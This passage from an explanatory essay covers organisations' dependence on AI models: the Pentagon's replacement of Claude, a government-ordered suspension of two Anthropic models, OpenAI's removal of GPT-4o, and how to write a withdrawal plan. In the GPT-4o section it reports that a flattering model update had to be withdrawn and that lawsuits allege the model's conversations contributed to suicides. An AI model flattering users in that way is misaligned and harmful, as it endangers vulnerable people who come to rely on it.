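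Hegseth's fear is a good reason to have a substitute, whoever is right about the law. Even a model from a supplier that accepts every lawful use can become unavailable through an outage or a cyberattack. The legal case also moved more slowly than the replacement, which Michael reported was 90% complete two weeks after Lin ruled for Anthropic. If an organisation replaces a supplier during a dispute, a court may overturn the reason for the change when going back would already require a second replacement.

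### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic's customers had far less warning in June 2026. On the 12th, days after the launch of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, the Commerce Department used export controls to make the company suspend both models, its two strongest, at very short notice. Customers went without them for 18 full days, until Anthropic restored them on 1 July.

The order covered only the two newest models, so most customers could probably return to the one they had been using the week before. For an ordinary application that sends prompts and uses the answers, that could mean changing a few lines of code. Hardly anyone could have cut staff or built a large product around Fable 5 in a few days. By the earlier test of dependence, little work would have stopped and a replacement was readily available, so the disruption was small for most people despite the lack of notice.

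People who needed capabilities that only the new models had had a harder time. Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that more than 30 professionals from industry and universities signed a letter asking the administration to release the model. They cited international competition and the need to repair vulnerabilities in networks. Security teams could go back to an older model or search by hand, but they would probably find fewer flaws. The letter doesn't show how many repairs the suspension delayed, and nobody seems to have counted them.

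The suspension would have been worse a year later, because integrators would have adjusted their products to Fable 5 by then and Anthropic might have retired the older models. An earlier model is a good fallback only until its retirement date, so a deployer should include that date in its plan.

The lack of notice may have been deliberate. If a government thinks a model is dangerous, giving customers a month's warning also gives attackers a month to use it. The Pentagon could allow six months because it was willing to keep using Claude, even in a war, while calling its maker a risk. Critics can argue that this shows the risk was not urgent, and supporters that it shows how badly the military needed a substitute. Customers can't expect long notice of an emergency withdrawal, so they need a fallback before it happens.

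### GPT-4o and personal attachment

People can also depend on a model emotionally. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT without notice. In April, OpenAI had withdrawn an update that made GPT-4o more flattering. Users protested the removal at once. Some had arranged their work around the model, while others wrote that they had lost a friend.

Sam Altman announced the next day that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it within days, though not for free users. Altman conceded that it had been a mistake to suddenly remove a model people depended on for their work. He also wrote that people seemed more strongly attached to particular AI models than to earlier technologies.

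On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. Altman had promised "plenty of notice" the previous August, but users got 15 days. This time OpenAI kept to its date, explaining that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. Programmers could still use it through the API.

That percentage makes the group sound smaller than it was. If 0.1% of the 900 million people who used ChatGPT each week in late February had chosen GPT-4o, that would be 900,000 people, though the number on any one day was probably lower. A usage figure also doesn't measure how much the model mattered to each person, because someone who talked to it every evening about a bereavement counts the same as someone who opened it by accident.

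The protests delayed GPT-4o's withdrawal by 190 days. The delay was reasonable for people who needed time to move their work, because OpenAI had removed the model to simplify ChatGPT, not because of an emergency. But the warmth many users valued is hard to separate from the flattery OpenAI had already had to correct. From late August 2025, families sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides. OpenAI has denied responsibility. If the claims are right, the delay kept some vulnerable people in contact with a harmful product.

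The users most attached to a model may be at risk both from using it and from losing it overnight. A developer could give them a fixed end date some months away, let them use the old and new models side by side, and direct people in distress to human help. It should decide on these steps before announcing the withdrawal, because once it has reversed one withdrawal, users have reason to think that protest will stop the next.

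OpenAI could also have learned about the attachment before August by taking GPT-4o away from a small, randomly chosen group of volunteers for two weeks and then interviewing them. The interviews would probably have revealed how users felt about losing the old model, which a test of GPT-5's answers would not have revealed.

### Writing a withdrawal plan

A *withdrawal plan* sets out how an organisation will stop using a system. The organisation should write it before the system goes into use, when no one's job or budget yet depends on keeping it. The table shows what the housing office could put in its plan for the summariser, and where the three cases fell short.

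| Part | The housing office's plan | Where it was missing or weak |
|---|---|---|
| Who can order it | Any caseworker can pause the tool for a day; the head of appeals decides on withdrawal | Claude at the Pentagon: two courts disagreed on whether the designation was lawful |
| Trigger | Two missed medical letters, a data breach, a retirement notice or a legal order | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: customers could not know in advance what would lead the government to act |
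| Notice | Staff hear the same day; tenants whose appeals will be late hear within a week | Fable 5 and Mythos 5: very little. GPT-4o: none in 2025, and 15 days in 2026 |
| Substitute | Caseworkers read the full files, most urgent appeals first; a second tool is ready | Claude: no other model had approval for classified systems |
| Rehearsal | Half a day without the tool every three months | GPT-4o: OpenAI learned how users would react only after removing it |
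| Record of cost | Hours worked, late appeals and errors, before and after | Claude: officials reported success without publishing figures |

Pausing the tool should be easier than restarting it. O'Brien and colleagues mention the cord that lets any worker on a Toyota production line stop it. A caseworker who finds a missing letter should have similar authority, because a day without summaries does little harm and she may be the only person who knows about the problem. Restarting requires more evidence, so the head of appeals should decide whether to do it after somebody has found the cause. The office should also write down what it would do if the supplier or a government switched the tool off without asking.

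The substitute has to be approved before the office needs it. Much of the Pentagon's delay came from reviews that it could have completed while Claude was still working. The housing office would need to sign a small contract with a second supplier, test that supplier's tool on the same fifty files and repeat the test once a year. Suppose this costs $3,000 a year and would save $60,000 in overtime and late appeals if the first tool disappeared. It is worthwhile if the chance of losing the first tool is above 5% a year (3,000/60,000). An office that thinks the chance is lower can rely on its caseworkers, as long as enough of them can still work through a full file.

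The second tool should run on a different developer's model. An open-weight model on the office's own computers is worth considering even if its summaries are worse, though the office would have to find and install any corrections itself.

A rehearsal should cover restoring the summariser as well as withdrawing it. When the summariser is switched back on, staff will have notes and half-finished letters that it has never processed, and someone has to enter them into the case files. The office should measure how long this takes, since appeals may still be running late while staff catch up.

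The record of the withdrawal's effects is the easiest part to neglect, because everyone wants to move on once the new system works. While the tool is still running normally, the office should record appeals decided per week, letters missed and hours per case. It can later compare these figures with those from the weeks without the tool and the first weeks with its successor. If appeals took no longer without the summariser, the office depended on it less than it thought and may not need to replace it. If they took twice as long, the head of appeals has a good argument for paying for the second tool.
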